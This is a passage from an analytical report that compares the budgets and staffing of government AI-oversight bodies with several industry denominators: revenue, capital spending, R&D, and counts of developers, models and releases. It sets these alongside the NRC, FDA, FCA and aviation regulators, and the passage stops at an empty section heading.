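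At $105 billion in revenue, the aviation rate gives about 3,040 auditors and the medical device rate about 690. Newer figures raise both estimates. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ehsan. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Their combined run rate of roughly $131 billion gives about 3,790 auditors at the aviation rate.

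Both companies sell worldwide and make up only part of the industry, whereas the old base was American and tried to cover the whole industry. You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, an analysis newsletter, of about $175 billion for all generative AI in June 2026, which counts money that passes through several companies only once. That estimate is the closest to Statista's figure in what it includes, but it is also worldwide.

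The American share of industry revenue can only be guessed. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a brief item on a Chinese financial news site, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the whole industry earned two-thirds of its revenue in the United States, its American revenue would be about $117 billion, nearly five times the 2024 base. That happens to be close to the worldwide revenue of the two largest companies, because their total excludes smaller firms but includes foreign customers, and the two roughly offset each other.

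| Revenue base | Amount | Auditors at the aviation rate | Auditors at the medical device rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US generative AI, 2024 | $25 billion | 720 | 160 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic worldwide, August 2026 | $105 billion | 3,040 | 690 |
| US generative AI, June 2026, if two-thirds of the world total | $117 billion | 3,370 | 760 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic worldwide, autumn 2026 | $131 billion | 3,790 | 860 |
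| All generative AI worldwide, June 2026 | $175 billion | 5,060 | 1,140 |

With any of the 2026 revenue figures, the staffing estimate has risen from "hundreds" to "hundreds to thousands" in about two years. The EU AI Office has 125 people and UK AISI has somewhat more than 100 technical staff, both well short of even the medical device figures.

The table assumes that the need for auditors rises in proportion to revenue, but evidence from bank supervision gives reason to doubt this. If the 0.6 elasticity for individual banks applied to AI companies, and their number stayed the same, growth from $25 billion to $131 billion would multiply the need by 2.7 instead of 5.2. The starting point would also be higher, because the $25 billion AI industry of 2024 was smaller than aviation's $63 billion, and under this elasticity a smaller industry needs more oversight per dollar. Scaling from aviation's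 1,822 auditors, with the same number of firms, gives about 1,050 for 2024 and 2,830 for autumn 2026. On these assumptions, the 2024 estimate was too low, and the new one in the table is too high by about a third. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI, and an estimate for banks is only a rough guide.

### How far the revenue figure moves

A regulator that set its staffing by AI revenue would have to decide which revenue to use, and the candidates differ a good deal.

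For example, *Scoop*, a report by Mills (2026) for the news site Axios, put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion in late September. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, cited a person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion. At the aviation rate, the $20 billion difference would correspond to about 580 auditors, several times the technical staff of UK AISI, even though OpenAI's models were the same on both dates.

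Run rates also magnify short-term changes. Anthropic calculates its own by adding 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times monthly subscription fees, so one busy month raises the annual figure. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion during October. Applying the aviation rate literally would have required 290 more auditors by the end of that month. Anthropic cautions in its filing that no outsider has verified the run rate, that holidays can affect it, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

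Booked revenue, which follows standard accounting rules, is steadier but gives a much smaller number for a company growing this fast. The quarterly figures in Rijo and Ehsan imply that Anthropic earned about $35 billion from October 2025 to September 2026, the months of CAISI's 2026 fiscal year. CAISI's $15 million is 0.043 per cent of that revenue, but only 0.019 per cent of the $81 billion run rate. CAISI looks 2.3 times worse off on the run rate only because that calculation compares its budget with revenue for a year that hasn't happened yet, instead of revenue for the same year.

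The choice between booked revenue and run rate would hardly matter for a mature industry, whose sales change little from year to year. Comparisons of AI with nuclear power should use booked revenue over the same period for both. The run rate is more useful for setting next year's budget because it is closer to the activity the regulator will face. The gap between the two measures is smaller for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but still noticeable. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, or $40 billion at an annual rate, while its September run rate was about $50 billion.

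Revenue forecasts are no better a basis for planning. An undated Epoch AI chart cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic expected four times or less. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so fourfold growth would have brought it to $36 billion, but it had reached $81 billion by the end of October. OpenAI, which started from about $21 billion, was close to its forecast. A staffing plan based on these forecasts would have been about right for one of the two largest firms but would have underestimated the other's revenue by more than half.

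Accounting rules add a smaller discrepancy. Both companies' models are sold through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep a share of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic books $100 as revenue and $20 as an expense, while OpenAI books only $80 as revenue on certain sales of this kind. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship, and that two firms with the same business can reasonably come to different answers.

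The accounting difference has a modest effect. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking sales OpenAI's way would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. On the $81 billion run rate that is $5 billion to $8 billion, which would lower the combined total by 4 to 6 per cent and the aviation estimate by 140 to 230 auditors. Partners such as Amazon and Google handled about 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to 东方财富网, which implies that they kept 13 to 21 per cent of the price of those sales. The difference can make a comparison between the two companies misleading, but it is too small to affect a critic's finding of a hundredfold gap between AI oversight and nuclear oversight.

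### Models that earn nothing

A more serious problem is that some of the models a regulator would most want to examine bring in no revenue. A company may use a new model internally for months, for research or to write its software, before it sells access, and industry revenue doesn't reflect the model until then. If the model can help people break into computer systems, it can already do so during those months, including for anyone who steals a copy.

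Free products are less of a problem for a revenue denominator than open-weight models, because most companies that give away a chatbot also sell a better one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run on rented computers without paying the developer. Any revenue from the model then goes to the hosting companies and the businesses that build on it. The regulator still has work to do, and may have more, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so testing beforehand matters more.

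You and Bye report that every company devoted to developing models other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Chinese laboratories and the French company Mistral, had a run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. At the aviation rate, each of them would justify fewer than 29 auditors, and Anthropic would justify about 2,340. But testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes about the same effort whichever company made the model. The AI income of large companies is also hard to separate out. Google sells its models through its cloud division and builds them into its search engine, and neither the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic nor a list of dedicated developers includes that income.

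In 2023, its first year of commercial sales, Anthropic had revenue of $41 million, according to Rijo. The aviation rate would have assigned it one auditor, and the device rate about a quarter of one. By then governments were worried enough about such companies to create the bodies that became CAISI and UK AISI. If those worries were reasonable, revenue was a poor guide to need when officials were deciding how much capacity to build.

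Revenue is a much better denominator for a regulator concerned mainly with everyday harms than for one concerned with rare, severe harms. Consumer fraud, biased hiring software and bad medical advice all depend on how many people use a product, and sales are a decent proxy for use. Ignoring unreleased models would matter little to a regulator focused on those harms. It is a more serious problem for rare, severe harms, which depend on what the most capable model can do. CAISI and UK AISI spend much of their time on these harms.

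### Budgets over revenue

With those reservations, the budgets can be divided by revenue. The AI figures in the table use the two companies' combined run rate of $131 billion, because both institutes test models that the companies sell worldwide. The NRC's budget can be divided by either what reactors earn at wholesale, about $35 billion, or what households and businesses pay for the same electricity, roughly $100 billion at an assumed retail price of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Much of the retail figure pays for wires rather than reactors.

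| Body | Budget | Revenue base | Budget per $1 billion of revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $15 million | $131 billion | $115,000 | 0.011% |
| UK AISI | $88 million | $131 billion | $670,000 | 0.067% |
| NRC, wholesale electricity | $971.5 million | About $35 billion | $28 million | 2.8% |
| NRC, retail electricity | $971.5 million | About $100 billion | $9.7 million | 0.97% |

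Per dollar of industry revenue, the NRC's budget is about 240 times CAISI's if reactor revenue is measured at wholesale prices, and 85 times if it is measured at retail prices. The ratio of the raw budgets is 65. Dividing by revenue widens the gap because AI companies now earn more than reactors do. At the start of 2026, when the two laboratories had a combined run rate of $30 billion, the same budgets would have given a wholesale ratio of about 56, below the raw ratio. The wholesale ratio more than quadrupled in ten months, entirely because AI sales grew.

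CAISI would need a budget of $3.6 billion to match the NRC's wholesale ratio, or $1.3 billion to match its retail ratio. Either budget is hard to defend as an estimate of need, since it would give CAISI more money than all of NIST. CAISI's present budget would match the wholesale ratio only if industry sales were $540 million, or the retail ratio only if they were $1.5 billion. The two laboratories' sales had already passed both amounts by the start of 2024.

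The argument that even a large error leaves CAISI far behind has some force. Using the retail figure and counting only the NRC's reactor safety programme, about half its budget, reduces the gap from 85 to about 44. Adding UK AISI's money to CAISI's, because both test the same models, reduces it further to about 6. These corrections only change what is counted. The remaining gap could still vanish or widen if a dollar of AI revenue and a dollar of electricity need different amounts of oversight.

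No budget is available for the EU AI Office, but its staffing can be compared with that of other regulators. It has 125 people, or just under one per billion dollars of the two companies' worldwide revenue. The rate is 30 times as high in aviation and seven times as high for medical devices, but only a fifth as high for credit ratings. The comparison overstates the EU's relative capacity, because Stein and colleagues counted only auditors, while the 125 are the AI Office's whole staff.

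Worldwide revenue is also a strange denominator for one government's regulator. If the United States, Britain and the EU each matched the aviation rate of 28.92 auditors per billion dollars of worldwide sales, together they would have three times that rate, and companies would go through much the same audit three times. Using each jurisdiction's own sales avoids the duplication and suits harms to local consumers, but it suits model testing badly, because a finding that a model is dangerous applies wherever people use it. An agreement to share test results would let each government do less testing than its share of revenue implies.

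### Charging fees on revenue

Revenue is useful for deciding who pays for regulation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal and harmful content. Online firms whose qualifying worldwide revenue reaches a threshold, currently £250 million, must pay Ofcom an annual fee unless they earn little in the United Kingdom. Qualifying revenue is the worldwide revenue connected with the parts of a service that the Act covers.

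Ofcom estimates the cost of its online safety duties, then recovers it through fees set in proportion to firms' qualifying revenue. If Ofcom needed £70 million, for example, and the liable firms had £350 billion of qualifying revenue in total, each would pay 0.02 per cent of its qualifying revenue. If their revenue doubled the next year and Ofcom's costs stayed the same, the rate would fall to 0.01 per cent and Ofcom would still collect £70 million. The ratio of fees to revenue would fall by design.

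The same arithmetic for AI shows why mistakes about revenue do less harm in a fee than in a staffing formula. Suppose Congress charged CAISI's $15 million to Anthropic and OpenAI in proportion to their run rates. Anthropic, at $81 billion, would pay about $9.3 million, and OpenAI, at $50 billion, about $5.7 million. If officials used the earlier report of $70 billion for OpenAI instead, OpenAI would pay about $7 million and Anthropic about $8 million. The error would overcharge OpenAI, but CAISI would still receive $15 million.

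## Capital spending and research spending as the denominator

Revenue comes from models that companies already sell. A regulator needs time to hire people and build tests, so it has to plan for the next models, which current investment pays for. Investment also covers work that brings in no sales yet, including models that a company uses only internally.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that in 2023 Anthropic had revenue of $41 million and spent $433 million on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run its models). Anthropic would have looked about ten times as big measured by compute spending as by revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 revenue was the larger figure, at $17 billion, while the research firm Sacra put spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion.

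Investment is therefore most informative about companies that spend much more on AI than they earn from it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta plans at least $135 billion of capital spending this year, but expects its Muse AI model to become profitable only once its revenue has grown. A regulator that measured companies by AI revenue would give Meta very little weight.

### Capex, research budgets and funding rounds

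People who cite "AI investment" may mean any of several quantities, which differ by a factor of almost 40.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, up from about $640 billion in their January guidance. Company statements match the newer total. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief told analysts to expect about $170 billion and that Amazon repeated its figure of about $220 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reaches $828 billion by taking the top of each company's range and including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

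Research and development (R&D) covers the staff and computing that go into new models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so this spending mostly appears in their accounts as a running cost rather than capital spending. Anthropic's R&D spending was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the trade publication R&D World. Doubling that gives $19.5 billion for the year, which is probably too low because Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half.

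OpenAI's research budget is harder to isolate. The company spent a total of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $16 billion of that spending went on compute, and OpenAI's president testified that the compute bill would reach $50 billion in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). If Anthropic's fourth quarter costs as much as its third, the two companies will together spend about $80 billion on compute this year.

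Some of that compute is used to serve customers and some to train new models. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion of costs to training and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates from Anthropic's published figures that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 per cent of the company's 2026 compute spending, with the rest going to research, free users and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public reporting on how the company divides its compute, which would make research spending much easier to use as a denominator.

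Venture funding and pledges are looser measures. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, but a company can leave such money in the bank for years. Pledges run over long periods and overlap. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Anthropic's compute commitments could reach $750 billion, including $111 billion to Google's cloud division, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some of the equipment Google has promised to buy will presumably run Anthropic's models, so adding the two totals counts it twice.

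| Denominator | Amount | CAISI ($15 million) | UK AISI ($88 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $730 billion | 0.0021% | 0.012% |
| Compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | About $80 billion | 0.019% | 0.11% |
| Anthropic's latest reported funding round | $65 billion | 0.023% | 0.14% |
| Anthropic's R&D, first half of 2026 doubled | $19.5 billion | 0.077% | 0.45% |

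CAISI has $1 for every $49,000 of the four companies' capex, and the EU AI Office has one member of staff for every $5.8 billion. CAISI's share could rise next year even if capex keeps growing. Fitzgerald thinks the companies' combined capex is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it does, and Congress grants the $27 million that the White House requested, CAISI would have about $1 for every $37,000.

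### Safety spending against capability spending

Campaigners often compare spending on making AI safe with spending on making it more powerful. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compared the $10 million then available to CAISI's predecessor with American investment in AI. The centre, a Washington advocacy group, gave no ratio, but it cited Stanford University's AI Index for private investment. The index put American private investment in AI at $67.2 billion in 2023, which implies a ratio of about 6,700 to one.

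Neither number in that ratio measures frontier development or the effort to make it safe. The $10 million was a ceiling for one agency, not total spending on AI safety. The private investment figure covers AI start-ups of all kinds, including firms that build products on someone else's model, but leaves out what Google and Meta spend from their own cash.

With 2026 figures, the choice of denominator alone moves the ratio from 49,000 to one (capex over CAISI's budget) to 1,300 to one (Anthropic's R&D over CAISI's budget). Gan cites Anthropic's report that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026, a ratio of about 16 to one. If that share held across Anthropic's R&D budget for the year, the company would be spending about $1.2 billion on safety, about 80 times CAISI's budget. One week is thin evidence, and a company has latitude in what it calls safety work,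 but the thousands-to-one ratios clearly reflect only government spending, not society's whole effort.

The best-known academic statement on the subject is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. The 25 experts wrote that oversight bodies need "far greater funding and talent than they are due to receive". The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), added the comparison that people tend to remember, $10 million a year for the American institute against $6.7 billion for the FDA. That is a ratio of 670 to one. Counting only the FDA's drug and device programmes would reduce it to something over 100 to one, and neither ratio accounts for the size of the two industries.

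Bengio and colleagues also asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. As evidence of a shortfall, they noted that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. Publication counts are a weak guide to spending, since companies don't publish everything and some safety papers cost very little to produce. Bengio and colleagues based the one-third figure on the stakes, not on an estimate of what the research would cost. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, a third would come to $6.5 billion a year, more than six times the NRC's budget.

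The request concerned research budgets, and the capacity a regulator needs may not rise and fall with them. Bengio and colleagues want developers to write "safety cases", structured arguments that a system will stay within acceptable limits, for governments to assess. If a company spent more on safety, its safety case might be better and take less work to check, or longer and take more.

A ratio of safety to capability spending is the right measure only if safety progress depends on the share of resources it receives and not on the amount. Gan's model makes exactly this assumption. Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

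½ + ½ √(s ÷ 5%)

where s is the share of a company's compute that goes to safety and 5 per cent is the starting share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth. A third of R&D compute would be about 18 per cent of all compute in the model, which would speed it up by nearly half. If a company doubled all its computing and kept the same shares, safety research would go no faster. Gan chose this curve for a scenario and did not estimate it from data. If the absolute amount matters instead, a small share of a huge budget could be plenty.

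Shares can also mislead when the base is fixed. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then for safety research over four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. If the promise covered only the chips OpenAI had in 2023, it amounted to about 20,000 chips, or 1.2 per cent of the later total. "Secured" may have included chips on order, which would make the figure higher.

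### What a year's capex pays for

Dividing by capex assumes that the money goes into the systems a regulator watches, but much of it doesn't. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter, or 65 per cent, and the rest included warehouses. (Fitzgerald puts the cloud share at over 73 per cent, which these figures do not support.) Even the AI chips have many other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google gives about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, and outside estimates put about half of Meta's in mid-2025 into the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Counting only half of the $730 billion would double CAISI's share to about 0.004 per cent.

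Capex also records several years' worth of equipment in the year a company buys it. Google's servers and networking equipment, about 65 per cent of its recent technical spending, last six years on its accounts, and its data centres last seven to 40. In an industry that only replaces what wears out, annual capex roughly equals the annual cost of the equipment in use. In a growing one it is much higher. If capex grows 70 per cent a year, as Epoch AI finds it has been doing, and everything lasts six years, the cost of equipment in use this year is one-sixth of the past six years' purchases added together:

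(1 + 0.59 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.07) ÷ 6 = 0.39

The equipment in use costs 39 per cent of this year's capex. Dividing by capex therefore makes the regulator of such an industry look about 2.6 times worse funded than dividing by the cost of equipment in use. Someone who prefers capex because it reflects future activity may accept this, but the resulting ratio isn't comparable with that of a regulator whose industry stopped growing long ago.

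Adding capex to developers' compute bills counts the same chips twice. SpaceX's capex paid for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. The chips therefore appear in both SpaceX's capex and Anthropic's costs. A critic can use capex for a comparison with the whole industry or compute bills for one with the developers, but not the sum of the two.

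Rising prices can also inflate investment figures. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent in 2026. A developer that rents the same chips for the same hours then appears to invest 30 per cent more, although it does no extra training. A memory shortage could have the same effect, since memory's share of the cost of AI chips' components has risen from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

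Over longer periods, better chips have the opposite effect. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while capex has grown about 1.7-fold. At those rates, a regulator whose budget followed capex would have 2.9 times as much money after two years, and one whose budget followed computing power would have 6.3 times as much.

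### Nuclear plants and drug makers

Assuming American nuclear plants spend about $6.50 on capital work per megawatt-hour, in line with recent industry costs, their capital spending on 780 million megawatt-hours comes to about $5 billion a year. The NRC's budget is about 19 per cent of that. The equivalent share for CAISI is 0.0021 per cent, so the NRC's is more than 9,000 times as large. The ratio between the two regulators was 65 to one for raw budgets and about 240 to one for budgets as a share of revenue at wholesale prices.

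Taken literally, the capex ratio implies that CAISI needs about $140 billion a year, more than 140 times the NRC's budget. The result is absurd because companies built most American reactors decades ago and now spend mainly on upkeep, but the NRC still has to inspect every reactor. The NRC's work depends on the stock of plants, while capex measures only additions to that stock.

Dividing both budgets by the stock of capital gives a more sensible answer. Replacing the country's 97 gigawatts of reactors at an assumed $10,000 per kilowatt would cost about $970 billion, and the NRC's budget is 0.1 per cent of that. The four technology companies have spent more than $2 trillion on capex over their lifetimes, by Fitzgerald's count, and CAISI's budget is at most 0.00075 per cent of that. The gap between the two regulators falls from more than 9,000 to one to about 130 to one. It would narrow further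 if the technology figure excluded warehouses and worn-out servers, or if the replacement price were based on recent American reactor projects, which cost well over $10,000 per kilowatt.

For R&D, the FDA is a better comparator, because it reviews the products of companies' research before they go on sale. Anthropic spent more on R&D in the first half of 2026 than each of seven large drug makers, including Merck, Pfizer and Eli Lilly. The seven together therefore spent less than $136 billion at an annual rate. The FDA's drug and device programmes cost more than $1 billion a year, which is at least 0.7 per cent of the seven companies' R&D and about nine times the equivalent figure for CAISI and Anthropic.

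The FDA figure is rough, and the agency also reviews products from hundreds of other firms. If those firms together spend as much on research as the seven do, the gap halves. Adding OpenAI's research to the AI side would widen it again. Even so, a gap of roughly five- to 20-fold is far smaller than thousands to one, and this denominator best matches what both bodies examine.

### Whether more spending means more to inspect

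Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre to run a model, then a second, identical one. Its capital spending has doubled, but the regulator has the same model to test. The second data centre lets more people use the model, which matters for everyday harms, but it does not change what the model can do.

Defenders of the investment denominator can reply that spending on training has been a good predictor of what models can do. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to increased scale, and finds that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. More capable models give a regulator more to test. For example, regulators had no need to check whether a model could run a cyberattack unaided when models could barely write a working program.

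This is a fair reply for training compute but a poor one for capex, most of which is spent on other things. Even for training compute, the need for oversight may not rise in proportion. Gan's model assumes that, at a given level of capability, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. If a regulator's workload followed that pace, quadrupling a company's compute would double the need for oversight. That is an elasticity of 0.5, close to the 0.6 that economists estimated for bank supervision, though Gan's figure is an assumption.

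Investment can also understate a regulator's workload when training costs fall. Bengio and colleagues reported that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Together those trends cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by a factor of 3.5 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $29 million a year later and $8 million the year after. By then many more developers could afford to build one. Each model would add little to the investment figures, but would still need testing if the original was dangerous enough to need it.

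## Firms, models and sites as the denominator

Regulators do much of their work on one firm, site, product or model at a time. An aviation inspector, for example, certifies individual aircraft types, and a tester at CAISI or UK AISI examines individual models. The number of these regulated entities therefore looks like a more direct measure of workload than revenue or investment. AI oversight also looks best funded by this measure, because so few companies build the most capable models.

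Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the world's top frontier developers, so the table divides the AI budgets by five. For comparison, the table includes the NRC, which oversees a few large sites, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator of financial firms, most of which are small. The FCA figures are rounded and refer to 2025–26.

| Body | Budget | Units | Budget per unit |
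|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $15 million | 5 frontier developers | $3 million |
| UK AISI | $88 million | 5 frontier developers | $17.6 million |
| NRC | $971.5 million | 54 sites with operating reactors | $18 million |
| FCA | About £780 million ($1.04 billion) | About 42,000 firms | About $25,000 |

The NRC's budget is about 240 times CAISI's per dollar of industry revenue, with electricity valued at wholesale prices, but the NRC has only six times as much per site as CAISI has per developer. UK AISI has almost as much per developer as the NRC has per site. CAISI has 120 times as much per developer as the FCA has per firm.

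The comparison with the FCA is a very poor guide to how much capacity an AI regulator needs. A firm the FCA regulates may be a mortgage broker with three employees, whereas Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter. The per-firm average also describes the FCA's own work poorly, because the FCA gives the largest banks dedicated supervisors and deals with small firms mostly in groups.

A better comparator would be a regulator of a few very large companies. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important American bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people. UK AISI has that many technical staff, but CAISI almost certainly doesn't.

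### The count as a legal choice

Epoch AI chose to track five developers. Legislators have drawn the line in other places, and the ratio moves with it.

JD Supra's *California SB 53* sets out the two tests in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (the arithmetic steps that training takes) is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before, it is a "large" frontier developer and has further duties. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, counts the exemption for smaller companies among the law's merits.

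Companies work out for themselves whether they meet these tests, so anyone else has to estimate the number covered. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. On these estimates, SB 53 would have covered two companies in mid-2025. But training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so all five leading developers have very probably passed 10^26 since. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is five companies or slightly more.

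The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that a model will meet it. The provider can argue that its model should not count, and the Commission can designate models on other grounds. The number of models classified as posing systemic risk therefore depends on both the threshold and officials' judgement.

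Epoch AI's list of 33 models from 12 organisations is a rough outside estimate of that category. It may be too high, because Meta was still training one of the models, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch AI made the list, and some developers may not sell in Europe. It may also be too low, because Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thinks fall below the threshold but can't rule out. Most of the 33 were already on the market in August 2025, and the AI Act as adopted gave their developers until August 2027 to comply.

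Counting organisations that have accepted obligations gives a different number. Gardhouse and colleagues report that 24 providers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta has refused. Many of the 24 are too small to have a systemic-risk model, so they make less work for the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

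| What counts as a unit | Count | CAISI per unit | UK AISI per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with a model estimated above 10^26 operations, mid-2025 | 2 | $7.5 million | $44 million |
| Leading frontier developers, September 2026 | 5 | $3 million | $17.6 million |
| Organisations with a model at or above 10^25, mid-2025 | 12 | $1.3 million | $7.3 million |
| Signatories of the EU code | 24 | $0.6 million | $3.7 million |
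| Models at or above 10^25, mid-2025 | 33 | $0.5 million | $2.7 million |
| The same, with the 22 doubtful models | 55 | $0.3 million | $1.6 million |

The highest figure is 27 times the lowest, and every count in the table is defensible. The EU AI Office has about ten staff for each of the 12 organisations, or five for each signatory.

A fixed threshold also captures more models as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI points out that any regulator using one must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. CAISI's present budget would then come to between $49,000 and $146,000 per model. In the same paper, a moving threshold that captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run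 so far gave a stable 14 to 16 new models a year.

California has provided for such changes by having its Department of Technology recommend updates to the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists five things the department must consider, and three of them concern how easily a company or an outsider can tell who is covered. That is sensible for a law, since companies need to know whether it applies to them. But a category that is easy to verify may contain companies that need very different amounts of oversight, which makes it a poor denominator.

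### Firms, models, updates and deployments

Suppose two developers each train one large model a year. The first releases its model and doesn't update it. The second releases its model and then publishes 19 improved versions. Counting firms or base models makes the two look like the same amount of work for a regulator, but counting releases makes the second look like 20 times as much.

How much testing a new version needs depends on how much it has changed. A version that costs less to run but has the same abilities needs only a quick check that nothing has broken, while one that has learned to use a computer on its own may need a full set of new tests. Epoch AI avoids the problem by counting a base model once, however many versions its developer builds on it. Californian law comes closer to counting updates. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026),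 it requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". A developer that considers a change insubstantial reports nothing, so the count of updates depends partly on the judgement of the companies the regulator oversees.

Counting models or firms also hides how unevenly the work is distributed. Of Epoch AI's 33 models, OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Those three of the 12 organisations made 19 models between them, while four made only one each. If a regulator gave every organisation an equal team, one team would follow eight OpenAI models and another would follow a single Huawei model.

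Like revenue, a count of releases misses models that companies use only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. Five developers would send 20 summaries a year, which state staff would have to read. A developer that released nothing that year would add nothing to a workload measured by releases, even though it would still send four summaries.

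Deployments are the unit closest to the harm. An AI agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision, can do more damage with access to a company's bank account than without it, even though the model is the same. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU's rules on this ground, because risks can emerge when someone gives an agent new tools or permissions long after its release. But there are millions of deployments, nobody has a list of them, and no regulator could test each one. They would be a useful denominator only for a regulator that sampled them, just as food inspectors visit a fraction of restaurants.

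Gardhouse and colleagues describe California and New York as shifting the trigger for heavier obligations from the model to the developer. That avoids arguments about which version of a model counts, but it leaves out capable systems from smaller companies. The major release is probably the best compromise for judging whether a regulator has enough staff, because releases can be counted and CAISI and UK AISI can plan a round of tests around each one. The internal work then needs a separate allowance for each firm.

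### How many people 24 releases would take

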